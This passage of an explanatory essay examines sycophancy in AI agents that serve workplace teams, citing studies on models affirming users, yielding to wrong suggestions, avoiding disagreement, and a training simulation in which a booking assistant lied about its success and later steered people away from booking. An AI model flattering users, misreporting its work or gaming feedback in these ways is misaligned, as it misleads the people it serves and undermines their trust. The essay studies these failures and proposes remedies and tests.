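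| Deniz | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Priya | 60% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Tom | 90% | 70% | 0.20 |
| Lena | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |

Pleasing Priya, Tom and Lena together earns 0.76 thumbs-ups, less than pleasing Deniz alone. Counting each person once doesn't change this, since nobody gives more than one thumbs-up per message. Tom reacts often, but the agent gains little by pleasing him because he often gives a polite thumbs-up even when he isn't pleased. These numbers are invented, and the closest measurement is the simulation by Williams and colleagues, which shows that a model can learn to treat people differently but not that it would favor the most responsive member of a group.

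An agent might also please whoever is present, and here the evidence from single users is stronger. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the researchers attribute this to the sycophantic answers mentioning the other person and their perspective less. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy.

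The slant can be mild. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that 62% of the considerations an unmodified AI raised supported the option a person was already leaning toward. If Mara asks the agent whether a daily call is a good idea, she will probably hear more reasons for it than Priya would, and each could come away surer of her own view. Naveed and Fain's figures on conflicts suggest something similar, since even the unmodified model told both sides they weren't at fault in about a quarter of cases.

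The agent can't do this in a thread that Mara and Priya are both reading, so it may give an answer that offends nobody, such as "Both approaches have real strengths." Naveed and Fain found that the unmodified model avoided direct disagreement in 81% of answers to questions about personal and social situations, compared with 54% for the objective version. Nobody measured whether a second reader makes this worse. An agent with no basis for choosing should say so, but to be useful it should also report that Mara wants a call and Priya wants a note.

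Developers could encourage vagueness by accident. Some train models on scores that another AI assigns using written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for "social harmony", which sounds like a reasonable goal for a workplace agent. The criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to value social harmony showed 4.0 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than one trained on the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly selected values gave mixed results.

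Colleagues can also talk an agent out of a correct answer. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, asked five models questions about images, kept the ones each model got right, and then had a user suggest a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models adopted it, averaged across the five:

| What the user did | In the first message | After the model had answered |
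|---|---|---|
| Simply stated the wrong answer | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claimed authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Claimed that others agreed | 39.8% | 41.3% |

Authority worked better in the first message and claims of agreement worked better in the follow-up, but neither worked as well as a plain statement. So an agent might accept a confident mistake from Omar as readily as one from Mara, and the problem isn't only deference to rank. Here, too, only one user was involved, and that user claimed that others agreed. Three real colleagues repeating the same error could have a larger effect.

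### Why a team might be harder to flatter

An agent may flatter less when people who disagree can all read its messages, a check that a private chatbot lacks. If it tells Deniz in the main channel that everyone wants a daily call, Priya can read the message and correct it. An agent that needs good reactions from both of them can't do well by always siding with one, and may do best by finding something they both like, as bridging-based ranking does.

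But this check depends on people objecting in public, which Tom, Lena and Omar tend not to do.

Much of what looks like sycophancy is just good service. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers haven't clearly distinguished sycophancy from personalization, and that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophancy. Naveed and Fain have since asked people to rate sycophantic assistants. In a team, it helps to ask whether a preference is about something that person gets to decide. An agent that shortens Deniz's own summaries because he likes them short is doing its job, since their length is up to him. But if it leaves out Priya's objection because he dislikes reading it, it is flattering him, because he doesn't get to decide what she said.

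Training on human feedback doesn't inevitably make a model sycophantic. Without any profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately in 0.2% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model. A company's choice of model may therefore matter more than the instructions it writes for the agent.

### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for what happened instead of how people reacted. Kongsilp's shopping models kept their early gains when they learned from true outcomes. A workplace agent could learn from whether it booked the right room, or whether its summary included every position stated in the thread. But no recorded outcome shows whether six people would rather write or talk, and to learn that, the agent still has to rely on what they tell it.

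Developers could also wait before asking for a judgment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A delay helps when time exposes the mistake, as when a traveler arrives at the airport without a ticket. It doesn't help if Mara never learns that the summary left something out, and Tom may be just as polite in two weeks as he is today. Han and colleagues add that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from its answers.

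When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice. They also added safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on standard tests.

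Instructions have drawbacks too. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. This helped when a preference conflicted with evidence, but made the model worse at using preferences it should have followed. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average performance in all four setups they tested, apparently because it made the model more likely to stick with answers that memory had already distorted.

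Separating the two uses of memory looks more promising for a team. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding a user's profile when a task calls for correction or disagreement. An agent could write its account of a discussion without consulting its notes on anyone's preferences, then use those notes only to adjust the length and format for each reader.

The team can also test the agent itself by giving it the same thread several times, with the request for a summary coming sometimes from Mara and sometimes from Priya. Each version needs a few runs, because Du found that models sometimes change their choice even when the prompt is identical. The summaries may well differ in length, but if Priya's objection regularly appears in hers and not in Mara's, the agent is telling Mara what she wants to hear.
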